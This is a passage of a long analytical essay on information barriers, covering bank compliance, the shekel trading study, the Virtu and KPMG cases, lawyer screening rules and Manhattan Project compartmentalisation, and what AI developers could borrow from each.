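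Other gaps were more mundane. Some private-side offices had glass walls, so a passer-by could read what was inside. Computer support and operations staff often worked outside any physical barrier, although they served employees who had confidential information. Some firms checked who had sent and received an email but not what it said, and others did not monitor internal chat rooms. After a deal closed, firms did not always keep the records of who had opened files in the online data room, so an investigator who noticed a suspicious trade a month later might be unable to check who had seen them.

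The examiners did see some effective technical controls, including software that opened deal files only to approved team members, and a block on copying files to removable storage. Some firms had turned off email address autocomplete so that bankers would not accidentally send a message to the wrong colleague.

A firm may be slow to stop leaks that benefit it. StarCompliance's *SEC Charges Investment Bank and Former ECM Syndicate Banker* describes a case involving block trades, in which a bank buys a large block of shares to resell to investors and loses money if the price falls before it can do so. According to the SEC's order, the bank told certain investors about forthcoming blocks, expecting them to bet on a fall in the price and then settle those bets with shares from the block. This gave the bank ready buyers and reduced its risk. The SEC found that the bank had failed to enforce its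 information barriers. To enforce them, compliance staff would have had to challenge a practice that made the bank's deals safer.

The 2012 report helps identify weak points, but the summaries of it do not show how many firms had each weakness or how often secrets led to improper trades. Finding out whether barriers stop leaks requires looking at what people on the other side of a barrier do when there is a valuable secret to pass on.

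### A test on every shekel trade

Lee and colleagues did this with records of foreign exchange trades in the Israeli shekel. The Bank of Israel requires large traders around the world to report these trades, including the names of both parties. The data cover nearly every shekel trade from January 2019 to March 2024, about 20 million in all.

Large banking groups own both investment funds and currency dealers that trade with clients. An information barrier separates a group's dealers from its funds, but not the funds from one another. Lee and colleagues used this difference to test whether the barriers matter.

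They first picked out the days on which a dealer made an exceptionally large trade, one in the top 0.1 per cent of its trades by value. They assumed that a firm trades most heavily when it has especially valuable information. If the dealer passed this information to a fund with the same owner, the fund should also trade more than usual around that day.

However, public news could make both the dealer and its affiliated fund trade. Lee and colleagues therefore compared the affiliated fund with funds that shared no owner with the dealer and had never traded with it. News should affect all of these funds, so any extra trading by the affiliated fund would suggest a private tip. They also checked that the two groups had followed similar trends over the previous five trading days. If the dealer and its affiliated fund had both acted on the same outside research, the fund would sometimes have traded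 first.

To confirm that the method could detect a tip, the researchers applied it to funds that regularly traded with the dealer but had a different owner. Earlier research had found that dealers share information with such clients. The researchers left out any client that traded with the dealer on the day of the large trade or in the next five days, so that those trades could not create the effect. They then ran the test in reverse, starting with large trades by funds.

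The results are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each firm's daily trading normally varies.

| Who made the large trade | Whose trading they measured | Barrier between them | Change that day, compared with unrelated firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer | Funds with the same owner | Yes | None detected; a rise above 0.53 is unlikely |
| Dealer | Funds that are regular clients | No, but different owners | Up 0.76 |
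| Fund | Dealers with the same owner | Yes | None detected; a rise above 0.082 is unlikely |
| Fund | Dealers it regularly uses | No, but different owners | Up about 0.18 |
| Fund | Other funds with the same owner | No | Up 1.80 |

Dealers and funds seemed to share information with their regular trading partners but not with affiliates across a barrier. Funds with the same owner and no barrier between them showed the largest response. The pattern also held during crises, including the start of the Covid pandemic. In over five years, dealers traded with their own groups' funds only four times, for a total of $5.51.

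Lee and colleagues conclude that the barriers are effectively enforced, and that affiliates would share a great deal of information without them. This is surprising because the dealer and the fund have the same owner, who could profit from a leak, and neither has reason to sue the other. Israeli regulators do not enforce these barriers, so Lee and colleagues credit foreign regulators, especially the SEC.

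### How far to trust the result

The evidence is stronger for large trades by funds than for large trades by dealers. When a fund makes a large trade, any undetected rise in its affiliated dealer's activity is probably less than half the rise the method detects among unaffiliated dealers. When a dealer makes the large trade, the affiliated funds' activity could have risen by as much as 0.53, about 70 per cent of the clients' response, without being detected.

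The averages over the day of the trade and the following days are less conclusive. For funds affiliated with the dealer, the average change is 0.016 with a standard error of 0.201, which gives a plausible range of about −0.38 to 0.41 for the true figure. The clients' average of 0.15 falls well inside that range, so these averages do not show that affiliated funds learned less than clients did.

The paper's detailed results also contain an exception. Lee and colleagues divided firms by how much of their trading consisted of swaps, a type of contract that accounts for half of all shekel trading by value. When both the dealer and the fund traded swaps more than most, affiliated funds increased their trading by 1.95 after a dealer's large trade, and affiliated dealers increased theirs by 0.45 after a fund's. Both results are statistically significant and suggest a leak, but they might be flukes,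 since Lee and colleagues tested many groups. One figure might also be a misprint, because the December 2024 draft gives the same standard error, 0.7148, for the 1.95 estimate and for an unrelated one about dollar trading. Nathan's *CV* (2026) still listed the study as a working paper in April 2026.

The large response among funds with the same owner may not come entirely from tips. A single manager might run several funds and place the same order for all of them, so their trading would rise together even if nobody had passed on inside information. The 1.80 figure may therefore overstate how much information dealers and funds would share if the barrier between them were removed.

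The study also left out options, and its data did not cover trades unrelated to the shekel. A fund that received a tip might use it in another market or cancel a planned trade, and neither would increase its shekel trading.

### Why earlier studies found leaks

Most earlier research, by contrast, found evidence of leaks across these barriers. Lee and colleagues cite eight such studies, in various settings, and one, by Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012), that found no evidence of leaks between trading desks and investment bankers. None of the nine uses data from after 2013, and many of the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis had not taken full effect by then.

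Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2023) present the most serious challenge. They found that a bank's traders earned higher returns on shares of companies the bank had already lent to than on other shares. General trading skill would not explain this, because a skilful trader should do well on the other shares too. Kondor and Pintér (2022) also found that funds made more money when their affiliated dealers did more of their business with well-connected clients.

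Lee and colleagues suggest that timing might explain their disagreement with Haselmann and colleagues, whose data run from 2012 to 2017, while the United States was phasing in the Dodd-Frank financial reforms. Barriers may have become stricter by 2019. This is plausible, but the studies also looked at different kinds of private information. A lender may learn about a borrower's finances months before the public does, which gives that information many chances to reach a trader, whereas an advantage in the currency market disappears within days.

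The studies also differed in whether they measured profits or trading volume. Higher profits can reveal a leak even if a trader buys no more shares than usual, but they can also come from knowing a company well. Trading volume is a poorer guide to whether anyone benefited, but the comparison with unrelated funds makes it easier to rule out public news as the cause.

These findings are compatible because the barriers between currency dealers and funds may now work well even if some information still passes from a bank's lenders to its share traders. The shekel study is good evidence that a barrier can hold between groups that have little need to work together and face an active regulator. It is weaker evidence for barriers around a bank's merger advisers, and weaker still for barriers between two research teams that share engineers and computers.

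### Virtu's shared password

The SEC's case against Virtu illustrates the risk of having a written barrier but leaving the data open. Virtu Americas, a broker-dealer, carried out share orders for large institutions and also traded for its own profit. Its traders could profit from knowing the details of a client's order. If a pension fund wants a million shares and has bought only the first hundred thousand, a trader who knows this can buy some, wait for the fund's later orders to push up the price, and then sell.

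Virtu told customers that "information barriers" and "systemic separation between business groups" kept their information safe, according to iTiger's *Virtu, a large market maker, to pay $2.5 million SEC fine*, a repost of a Reuters story. In a September 2023 complaint, the SEC alleged that this was false and that, from January 2018 to April 2019, employees could look up customers' names and trades with a generic user name and password that were widely known and often shared. The SEC said "virtually all employees" of a Virtu subsidiary had access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virtu to Pay $2.5 Million in SEC’s Client Trade Data Case* (2025).

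A shared password lets in people who should be kept out, and it makes the access record almost useless because every user appears under the same name. Investment Executive reports that, according to the SEC, Virtu did not track who opened the data and so could not determine whether its traders had used it. An honest trader would have found it just as hard to prove that he had never looked at the data.

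Virtu said it had voluntarily told the SEC in 2019 that more employees than intended might have been able to see the data. It added that the problem coincided with moving a newly acquired business into one of its databases. Any growing company could make the same mistake, because engineers can move data to a new system without recreating the permissions that protected it in the old one.

The case ended on 2 December 2025 with a court-approved settlement. Virtu Americas agreed to pay $2.5 million and accepted a permanent order not to violate Section 15(g), according to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025). It neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The SEC dropped its other claims against the company and all its claims against the parent, Virtu Financial. In 2023 the SEC had accused both companies of misleading customers about the barriers, according to NYU Law.

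No court therefore decided whether the password was as widely shared as the SEC claimed, and nobody has shown that a trader misused the data. The SEC could still pursue the case because Section 15(g) concerns the quality of the barrier. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) notes that the SEC's 2026 examination priorities include access controls and how firms manage data.

### What AI developers can copy

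An AI developer could easily adopt the crossing log. Each time someone joined a compartment or received a summary from one, the developer would record their name, what they learned, who approved it and when. If details of a secret project appeared in the press, investigators could start with the people who knew them at the time. The log would also help employees prove that they had permission to discuss a project. Everyone would need an individual account, because otherwise the log, like Virtu's records, could not show who had seen the information.

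A control room with a central list would notice patterns that can't be seen in separate project lists. For example, five project leaders might each admit the same engineer for a good reason without realising that she now knew about five secret projects. The control room would be an attractive target for spies, but it could hold less sensitive information than a bank's. Compliance staff at a bank have to know that the deal involves Birch before they can check trades in Birch, whereas a developer's control room could do much of its work with codewords and names, without learning what the projects were about.

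Developers also have managers above the barrier. An executive might hear about a customer's unreleased product while overseeing a team that is building a competing one. The developer could record what the executive hears and have someone else make decisions about the competing product. It would be harder to find a substitute for a chief scientist who has to compare secret projects and decide which gets more computing power, so a record of what the scientist learned may be the only practical control.

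Surveillance will catch less at an AI developer than at a bank. If the saleswoman buys Birch shares, a broker records the time, price and account, which compliance staff can compare with the crossing log. Bets on a model launch also leave records. But an engineer could describe a training technique to a friend at a rival company during a walk. The friend might try it, and the rival's model might improve several months later. Neither company would have a record of the conversation, and the engineer's employer could not inspect the rival's code. Even if the rival published the technique, it could say that its own researchers had thought of it.

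For this reason, no developer could repeat the shekel study on its own secrets. A developer could instead run a smaller test by asking a few trusted employees to try to learn about projects they do not work on, and counting how often they succeed. This would measure how easily information crosses the barrier inside the company, but not how much of it reaches competitors.

Restrictions on use are also harder to apply to a technique. The saleswoman can easily avoid one company's shares, and the restriction can end once the secret no longer matters. A researcher who learns how another team made its model cheaper to train cannot forget the idea when she designs her next experiment, and it may stay valuable for years. The bank can tell the saleswoman about Birch and watch what she does next, but a developer has to be more careful about whom it tells.

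Developers also have weaker legal reasons to maintain barriers. Under Section 15(g), the SEC can penalise a broker-dealer for a poor barrier before anyone proves misuse, and Rule 10b5-1 gives a firm with a good barrier a defence that lets it keep trading. A developer that is not a broker-dealer does not face that penalty, and its research teams do not need that defence to keep working. Its business customers could demand protection in their contracts, but they should also ask for someone to test the permissions and inspect the access log, since Virtu's customers had been told about barriers too.

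## KPMG, Prince Jefri and confidentiality screens in law firms

Regulators do most of the checking of banks' information barriers, so a bank's customers may never learn that its barrier is weak. But if a law or accountancy firm that knows a client's secrets starts working for his opponent, the client can ask a court to decide, before anything leaks, whether the firm's barrier is good enough. The leading English decision is *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), in which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, stopped one of the world's largest accountancy firms from investigating a former client.

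### What KPMG knew about the prince

Prince Jefri, the youngest brother of the Sultan of Brunei, chaired the Brunei Investment Agency for many years. The agency, which began in 1983, manages the government's reserves, and KPMG had audited its main funds from the start.

Between 1996 and 1998 the prince also used KPMG for his own affairs. He was involved in a major lawsuit, and KPMG's forensic accountants, who investigate finances for use in court, did much of the work his lawyers would normally have done. They interviewed witnesses, reviewed draft legal papers and suggested ideas for cross-examination. They also learned what he owned, where it was, which companies held it and how he had paid for it. In all, 168 KPMG staff worked for him, and the firm earned about £4.6 million. KPMG called the main job Project Lucy.

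The lawsuit settled in March 1998, and KPMG's work for the prince ended by mid-May. By then he had lost the Sultan's favour. That summer the government began to investigate large transfers out of the agency's funds, and in early July the agency asked KPMG to help trace the money. Three partners discussed the request with the firm's solicitors. They decided that KPMG had no conflict of interest because it no longer acted for the prince.

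The new job, Project Gemma, could have led to civil or even criminal proceedings against Prince Jefri. Both sides later accepted in court that some of what KPMG had learned on Project Lucy was or might be relevant to the new work. KPMG did not tell the prince about the job or ask for his consent.

### Why the barrier was not enough

To keep the prince's confidential information from the Project Gemma team, KPMG chose a lead partner who had never received any and admitted staff only after they confirmed that they had none either. Most of the team worked in Brunei, and those in London used a restricted room in a different building from the forensic department. Project Gemma had its own file servers. KPMG deleted its electronic records of Project Lucy and had its solicitors hold the paper ones. The solicitors interviewed everyone on Project Gemma and contacted 146 people who had worked for the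 prince, all of whom said they had not discussed confidential matters outside their team. They could not trace another 23, who had left the firm.

The courts disagreed about whether this was enough. A High Court judge ordered KPMG to stop work on Project Gemma in September 1998. The Court of Appeal overturned the order by two votes to one. The majority warned that it set an "unrealistic standard" for large international firms (quoted in McVea, 2000, *Heard it through the Grapevine*). The five Law Lords then unanimously restored the order.

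Lord Millett, who gave the main reasons, was worried by the number of people involved. About 50 people worked on Project Gemma, and 11 of them had done some work for the prince, though KPMG said that none of the 11 knew anything confidential. Both teams kept changing as people joined from other projects and later went back to them. Lord Millett thought this made it very difficult to prevent someone from accidentally revealing a secret.

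He also objected that KPMG had created the barrier for one occasion, inside a single department. He thought an effective barrier had to be "an established part of the organisational structure of the firm", and should not depend on sworn statements from the staff concerned. CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) notes that the court accepted KPMG's extensive experience with information barriers. KPMG still lost, because the prince was entitled to protection from the particular risk that Project Gemma created.

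The court did not require proof that KPMG had leaked anything. Lord Hope explained that it may be very difficult to establish afterwards who passed on a secret, when, and with what consequences. The client therefore needs protection in advance, because a court may be unable to compensate him later.

This protection harmed the investment agency. KPMG had already spent more than 7,500 hours on the investigation, and its barrister told the Court of Appeal that the work had come to a "grinding halt", according to Accountancy Age's *Online Extra*. Few other firms could have taken over such a large job, and the agency did not want to share its secrets with another firm. The Lords limited the harm by letting KPMG continue as the agency's auditor.

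### What a firm has to prove

Under the Lords' decision, a firm has a duty to keep a former client's information confidential, "not merely to take all reasonable steps to do so." Lord Millett adapted a Canadian court's test, which required convincing evidence that a firm had taken "all reasonable measures" to prevent disclosure. He replaced "all reasonable" with "effective", so a firm can lose even if it took every reasonable measure.

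The former client must show that the firm holds his confidential information and that the information is or may be relevant to work for someone with an opposing interest. The firm must then prove that the information will not reach the people doing that work. The court presumes that information moves around inside a firm. The risk of disclosure must be real rather than "fanciful or theoretical", but it can be small.

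The High Court of England and Wales applied these rules three months later in *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999). The accountancy firm Robson Rhodes was helping 659 investors in the Lloyd's insurance market sue another firm, Pannell Kerr Forster (PKF), for negligence. Robson Rhodes then announced plans to merge with PKF, and the investors asked the court to prevent the merger until after their trial.

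Robson Rhodes argued that the investors should at least describe how a damaging leak might happen. The judge, Mr Justice Laddie, disagreed, because nobody can tell in advance how mistakes will be made. But he refused to block the merger. Only four professional staff and perhaps a couple of secretaries knew the investors' secrets, and one of the four had already left. He thought a strict enough barrier around the remaining three would work.

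Until judgment in the investors' lawsuits, those three could not share work premises or have any professional contact with anyone who had worked for PKF on the disputed audits or the lawsuits. PKF had to use its best endeavours to identify these people to the investors' solicitors. The three swore that they had disclosed nothing beyond what their affidavits described. Robson Rhodes sent its documents to its solicitors and deleted its electronic records, apart from one copy that the solicitors kept. The investors could appoint an independent computer auditor, and Robson Rhodes would pay if the auditor found a breach.

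The judge did not ban social contact, because he considered a leak at a party too unlikely once the three were separated at work. He also did not read Lord Millett as forbidding every barrier that a firm sets up for one occasion. He said that a permanent barrier is more likely to work, but that the crucial question is "will the barriers work?"

### American rules for lawyers who change firms

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules that US states adapt for their own lawyers. Under Rule 1.10, one lawyer's conflict of interest normally disqualifies everyone else at her firm. Without an exception, a firm that hired a lawyer from the opposing firm might have to drop the case. The ABA therefore allows the new firm to screen her from the case.

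Under the definition published by the D.C. Bar, screening a lawyer means isolating her from any participation in a matter through timely procedures that are "reasonably adequate under the circumstances" to protect the information. This standard is more lenient than Lord Millett's, which requires effective measures. A screen includes denying the lawyer access to the firm's files on the matter (Spahn, 2022, *ABA Model Rules Specific Notes*).

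The firm must set up the screen promptly because a screen cannot undo what the new lawyer has already told colleagues. The screened lawyer must not receive any part of the fee from the case, so she has less reason to help win it. The firm must also promptly notify the former client in writing. Legal Ethics Texas' *Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct* requires the notice to describe the screen.

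States disagree about whether a lawyer's new firm may screen her if she was heavily involved in the earlier case. The ABA would allow a screen even if she led it. California permits one only if she did not substantially participate in the same or a substantially related matter, according to the Bar Association of San Francisco's *Ethical walls are not a panacea for imputation of conflicts*. Ohio similarly bars everyone at the new firm from knowingly taking the other side if she had substantial responsibility for the case, according to OBLIC's *Prof Cond R 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest General Rule* (2025).

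A screen around one newly hired lawyer is more credible than KPMG's barrier. *Conflicts of Duty* (Goubran, 2006) reports this as one reason for treating lawyers who change firms differently. A newcomer has no old friends on the other side of the screen, and the firm can separate her before she learns who works on what. When a whole team knows the secrets, the firm would have to trace each member's colleagues, habits and past projects.

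### Can a former client check the screen?

A former client can't see inside the firm, so he has to trust people who may gain from breaking their word. McVea quotes an Australian judge who thought the grand name "Chinese wall" disguised something "relatively novel and porous".

Since 2009, the ABA has required both the firm and the screened lawyer to certify that they are complying, at reasonable intervals if the former client asks in writing and again when the screen ends. Downey Law Group's *Ethics Screens* (2011) suggests that the ABA wanted especially strict requirements because an earlier proposal to allow such screens had failed. A false certificate would put its signers at risk of professional discipline, but it is still a statement by the people the client is worried about, much like the sworn evidence that Lord Millett was reluctant to rely on.

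Courts and auditors can provide a more independent check. Washington State's *Rule LLLT RPC 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest General Rule*, for technicians licensed to do limited legal work, lets a former client request updated affidavits and ask a court to review or supervise the screen. The computer audit in the Robson Rhodes case let the investors test the firm's promises about its records. Neither method can detect a quiet conversation, so it matters a great deal that the English rule doesn't require the client to find the leak. The firm loses if the evidence about the barrier is unconvincing.

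Some lawyers reply that modern firms could not operate without screens, which is a good reason to want screens to work but not evidence that they do. McVea cites one who said that the City of London would grind to a halt if firms applied the confidentiality rules literally, because it had too few good financial lawyers.

### A researcher who joins a rival developer

No court has ruled on how these tests would apply to an AI researcher who changes employers. The ABA's rules bind only lawyers, and the Lords ruled on accountants who had done lawyers' work. A researcher's duties depend mainly on her contract and on trade secrets law, so the tests can be applied to her only by analogy.

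Brian Sweet left the US regulator that inspects auditors to join KPMG, one of the firms it inspected. He testified that on his fourth day he told his new boss, Thomas Whittle, that he knew which audits the regulator planned to inspect that year and had taken documents with him. POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme* reports that Whittle asked for the list the same evening.

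Suppose Mara works for an outside evaluator with deep access to the models of two competing developers, Larch and Rowan, and Rowan offers her a job. She knows a secret technique that makes Larch's models cheaper to train, and she knows of a fault in Larch's monitoring that Larch hasn't yet repaired. She also helped write the unpublished questions that the evaluator will use to test Rowan's next model.

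Under the English test, Larch could use its access records to show what Mara had seen. Larch's technique would clearly be relevant to Rowan's research, so Rowan would have to show that its screen was effective. The ABA's rule would also permit a screen. A rule like California's or Ohio's would not permit one if Mara had played a substantial part in testing Larch's models. A law firm in that position would give up the case, but Rowan could hardly give up training models, so it would have to withdraw Mara's offer or wait until her knowledge was out of date.

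If Rowan did hire her, the screen might look like this.

| What Mara knows | What she may not do at Rowan | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Larch's training technique | Design, review or choose training methods in the same area | After a year, or when Larch publishes it if that is sooner |
| The fault in Larch's monitoring | Test Larch's systems or advise anyone who does | When Larch confirms the repair |
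| The evaluator's unpublished questions | Train the model due for testing, or prepare it for the test | When the evaluator has replaced the questions |

The choice of one year is a judgement. RAND's figures imply that a technique that halves the computing power needed gives a lead of roughly eight months. A year would probably outlast that lead, though a more important technique might need longer. Mara could meanwhile work on something unrelated, such as preventing people from misusing Rowan's released models.

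Rowan would have to block her access to the relevant code, documents and chat channels before her first day, and make sure its internal AI assistant could not show her that material either. The evaluator should remove her from work on both companies even earlier, when she starts discussing the job.

Blocking files would not be enough. One of the Lloyd's investors told the court that PKF might learn something from "even an innocent answer, or a silence". If a Rowan engineer described two training methods to Mara and she seemed interested in only one, the engineer might guess which had worked at Larch. Rowan would need to tell the engineers clearly not to consult her about their work. It should also not pay her a bonus that depends on the project, although any shares she held in the company would still give her some interest in its success.

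Certification is harder here than in a law firm. Both sides in a lawsuit know what the case is about, but Larch can't list the secrets Mara knows for Rowan without giving them away, and Rowan can't tell Larch which projects she must avoid without revealing that they exist. The two companies could appoint an independent lawyer with a technical adviser to receive both lists in confidence and set the restrictions. Mara and the head of compliance at Rowan would certify every three months, and again when the restrictions ended, that they had complied. The lawyer would check Rowan's access records and tell Larch only whether they supported the certificates.

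Rowan could make a stronger case if it already divided its research into compartments. The lawyer could then check that Mara had stayed out of two or three of them. If most of its staff could read most of its code, Rowan would have to build a special barrier for Mara, who would still hear about other projects at lunch. Separate premises would be difficult too. In the Robson Rhodes case the judge could ask for the names of everyone on the other side, but half of Rowan's researchers might work on training methods in some way.

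A screen would be much less convincing if Rowan hired ten of the people who had developed Larch's technique. Rowan would have to keep all ten away from the subject they knew best, even though it had presumably hired them for that knowledge.

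## What compartments cost: the Manhattan Project and wartime patent secrecy

A company that hires ten researchers and then keeps them away from the subject they know best loses work they could have done. The shekel study and the KPMG case were about whether barriers hold, and neither measured that loss. Wartime America offers better evidence of it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept strict compartments at most of its sites and looser ones at the laboratory that designed the weapons. During the war, the US Patent Office also ordered applicants to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, then lifted most of the orders when the war ended.

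### Groves's rule and the Los Alamos exception

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the project, wanted each person to know only what the job required. A spy in one compartment could then betray only what that compartment held. Groves also worried about distraction. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he wanted the scientists to spend all their time on the bomb and resist side interests that would have been harmless in peacetime. Scientists couldn't be drawn into a colleague's problem if they never heard about it.

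Groves also had much more than a physics laboratory to run. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, points out that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many parts the project depended on. Most workers at the uranium plants could do their shifts without knowing what the uranium was for, so compartmentalization may have seemed to do almost no harm there.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in New Mexico, wanted his scientists to talk freely to one another. In return he accepted tight controls on leaks to the outside, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. By June 1943 he had settled the internal rules. Staff could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or protect secrets more easily, which is a looser test than need-to-know. Group leaders could release particular facts, and division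 leaders could recommend a cleared person for general access. The library kept a list of who could read what. The laboratory did not regulate conversation, but it urged people to think before they spoke.

The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium. Ben Diven, who worked there, recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Innovation Through Teamwork* that every staff member, probably hundreds of people, could attend, and that Oppenheimer insisted they could discuss everything. Groves complained that people were talking too much about the project as a whole. Oppenheimer answered that the colloquium was good for morale, and they agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of engineering details at the Chicago and Oak Ridge sites, and of production schedules, although Los Alamos badly needed this information.

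Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy at Los Alamos, resigned in April 1943 because he thought the barriers between sites would prevent effective contact with the rest of the project. *Here's your damned organization chart*, an account of the laboratory's early organisation, quotes his complaint that Oppenheimer had to work with "three hands tied behind" his back.

Oppenheimer could be this open inside the laboratory partly because the army had isolated it from the outside. At first, residents could leave the area only in emergencies. Censors read their letters, and army security agents watched the nearby towns. An AI developer whose engineers go home to San Francisco every evening could hold a similar colloquium much more easily than it could impose that isolation.

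### The uranium at Oak Ridge

The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the explosive kind, from the rest of the uranium. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman describes how the information barrier between Los Alamos and Oak Ridge hid a serious danger at the plant.

Staff at Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring the uranium-235 in their samples, even though Los Alamos sent instructions. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, insisted on going to watch them. The army objected that its policy was to keep Los Alamos information in one place, but eventually allowed the visit. At the plant, he saw workers wheeling a container of uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they said yes.

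The army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and reasoned that that much would never collect in the plant. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium atoms far more effectively. Feynman recalled that perhaps a hundredth of that amount could start a chain reaction in water, and the radiation could kill people nearby.

Two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe quantities of uranium, and Feynman flew to Oak Ridge with the results. He found more boxes of uranium than Segrè had reported, because some stood in another room on the far side of the same wall. Staff could reduce the danger simply by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keeping the boxes further apart.

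The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to hand over these rules without explaining the physics. Feynman didn't believe people could follow the rules without understanding them. Using a line Oppenheimer had given him, he replied that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew how it worked. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge's engineers then set up groups to do their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

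Staff at either site were unlikely to see the danger on their own. Those at Oak Ridge knew where the uranium was kept but not how neutrons behave in water, while those at Los Alamos knew the physics but not the layout. Segrè found the problem by luck, on a visit about faulty measurements. Groves later testified that he had told people on the project to telephone him directly if they thought anything would delay the bomb by even a day, but workers who didn't know anything was wrong had no reason to call.

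The episode is a strong argument against keeping a hazard secret from the people who handle it, but a weaker one against compartments in general. Feynman told the engineers about neutrons, cadmium and spacing, and they didn't need the bomb's design. One safety specialist with access to both sites might have found the danger earlier. Nobody tried relying on the rules alone, so whether they would have failed is unclear. The evidence is also Feynman's own recollection, years later, of an episode in which he is the hero, and he may have exaggerated in claiming that the plant would otherwise have blown up.

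### A computing team that learned what it was computing

Los Alamos had its own barriers, which mostly affected people below the rank of scientist. The army sent the laboratory a group of bright young recruits to run punch-card machines that calculated how much energy the bomb would release. Nobody told them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. Then Feynman took over the group, and Oppenheimer got permission for him to explain the purpose of the work. They finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times their earlier rate.

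Feynman credits the explanation, but other things changed too. The previous supervisor had stopped supervising and was making one machine print tables nobody needed. The team also began to run two or three problems at once. If that alone doubled or tripled the output, everything else, including the explanation, accounts for a factor of three to four and a half.

The explanation may still have contributed to the new methods, because the team started inventing improvements once it knew what the work was for. Previously, when a wrong number got into a pack of cards, the operators went back and redid the work. Now they noticed that an error affected only nearby cards at first, so they reran about ten cards around the mistake while the full pack of 50 kept going. A sharp operator who didn't know about the bomb might also have spotted this, but he would have had less reason to look.

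### Two spies at the more open site

Klaus Fuchs, one of the nineteen members of the British mission at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the design of atomic weapons. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets data about implosion, a method of detonating a bomb by crushing its core. Neither knew that the other was spying. According to the Department of Energy, Hall's material confirmed and added to what Fuchs had provided.

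The fences, censors and security clearances did not stop either man. The case also suggests that wide access can help a foreign government confirm leaked secrets. When two people can independently report the same secret, the government can compare their accounts and be more confident that neither is mistaken or planted. Smaller compartments would make such double reports rarer.

But the two men's spying does not prove that the colloquium was a mistake. Both could attend it because they were scientists, but they also worked on the weapon, and even Groves's rule would have let them know what their own jobs required. To work out how much harm openness did, an investigator would have to separate the secrets each man learned through his job from those he picked up in meetings. The library's list could help with documents, but the laboratory did not control conversation. The benefit of openness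 is also uncertain, because nobody can say how long the bomb would have taken under stricter rules.

### What happened to secret patents

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied thousands of secret patent applications, which offer evidence of how often secrecy does harm that a few stories about physicists can't. From July 1940 the Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret and suspend the application, and applicants could not appeal. During the war it did this to about one application in 25, including many on radar, codes and synthetic rubber. Gross identified 8,475 of the roughly 11,200 secret applications in government archives, and 6,353 of those had become patents by 1979. He excluded the Manhattan Project's own patents, which generally stayed secret for much longer.

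Gross compared inventions by how long their secrecy orders lasted, because officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy and a simple comparison of secret and open patents would mislead. The government lifted most of the orders on 30 November 1945, so an application from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years and one from early 1945 for less than a year. He counted the later patents that cited each invention as a rough measure of how much work followed from it.

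Among inventors without government research contracts, long secrecy seems to have reduced later work. Secret patents filed in 1945, which were kept secret for less time, were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive any citation than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for citations to open patents from the same years and fields. The difference came mainly from citations in patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make people permanently forget the ideas.

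He found no clear effect among government contractors or across all the patents together. Contractors could ask to share a secret invention with reliable partners, which might explain why they suffered less. But they also had a customer for their work, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing.

Gross found that secrecy did not measurably change how often firms cited their own earlier inventions. He checked this to see whether the later secret patents were simply better, in which case firms should have cited their own more often too. The result also fits the idea that people who already know a secret can keep building on it, and that outsiders bear the loss. A compartment inside a company could therefore have a similar effect on the colleagues it excludes. This is only suggestive, because Gross did not observe who knew what within each firm.

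Firms also moved away from fields in which they had received many secrecy orders. Gross's estimates imply that a firm whose wartime applications in a field were all made secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than a firm with almost none made secret. The gap was still about 25 points in 1956–60. Among small firms, it was 67 points in 1946–50. Some firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead of patents, but Gross doubts this because he would then expect large firms to react most.

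The single firm he examined most closely was the chemical manufacturer Du Pont. He searched five of its product catalogues for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. Terms from secret patents were almost entirely missing from the 1944 and 1946 editions, while about a tenth of the new terms from non-secret patents appeared. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. The test measures what Du Pont offered for sale, not what researchers in its different laboratories could tell one another, and good measurements of secrecy between teams in one company seem to be lacking.

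The orders appear to have kept inventions out of print. Gross tracked 1,143 new words from wartime patent titles, nearly 100 of them from secret patents, in the text of other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Before 1945, the words from secret patents were no more common than other new words. Their use jumped when the orders ended. This is good evidence about publication but not about espionage, since a spy who learns a secret doesn't publish it. Other wartime security rules probably also helped keep the inventions out of print.

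### How an AI developer could measure the costs

OpenAI staff complained that project tents slowed them down, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether the benefits of strict separation outweighed the drawbacks. Neither group had measurements that could resolve the question. A developer could collect some, but it should start before it puts up a barrier so that it has a baseline.

| Cost | What to count | What could mislead |
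|---|---|---|
| Duplicated work | Experiments that repeat one from another compartment, and the computing time they used | Some repeats are deliberate checks |
| Slower problem-solving | Days taken to solve similar problems with and without access to another team's notes | Some teams have harder problems |
| Missed hazards | Dangers that a reviewer with access to both sides finds and neither side had reported | A count of zero may only mean that the reviewer missed them |
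| Weaker morale | Survey answers, transfer requests and resignations | People also leave for better pay |
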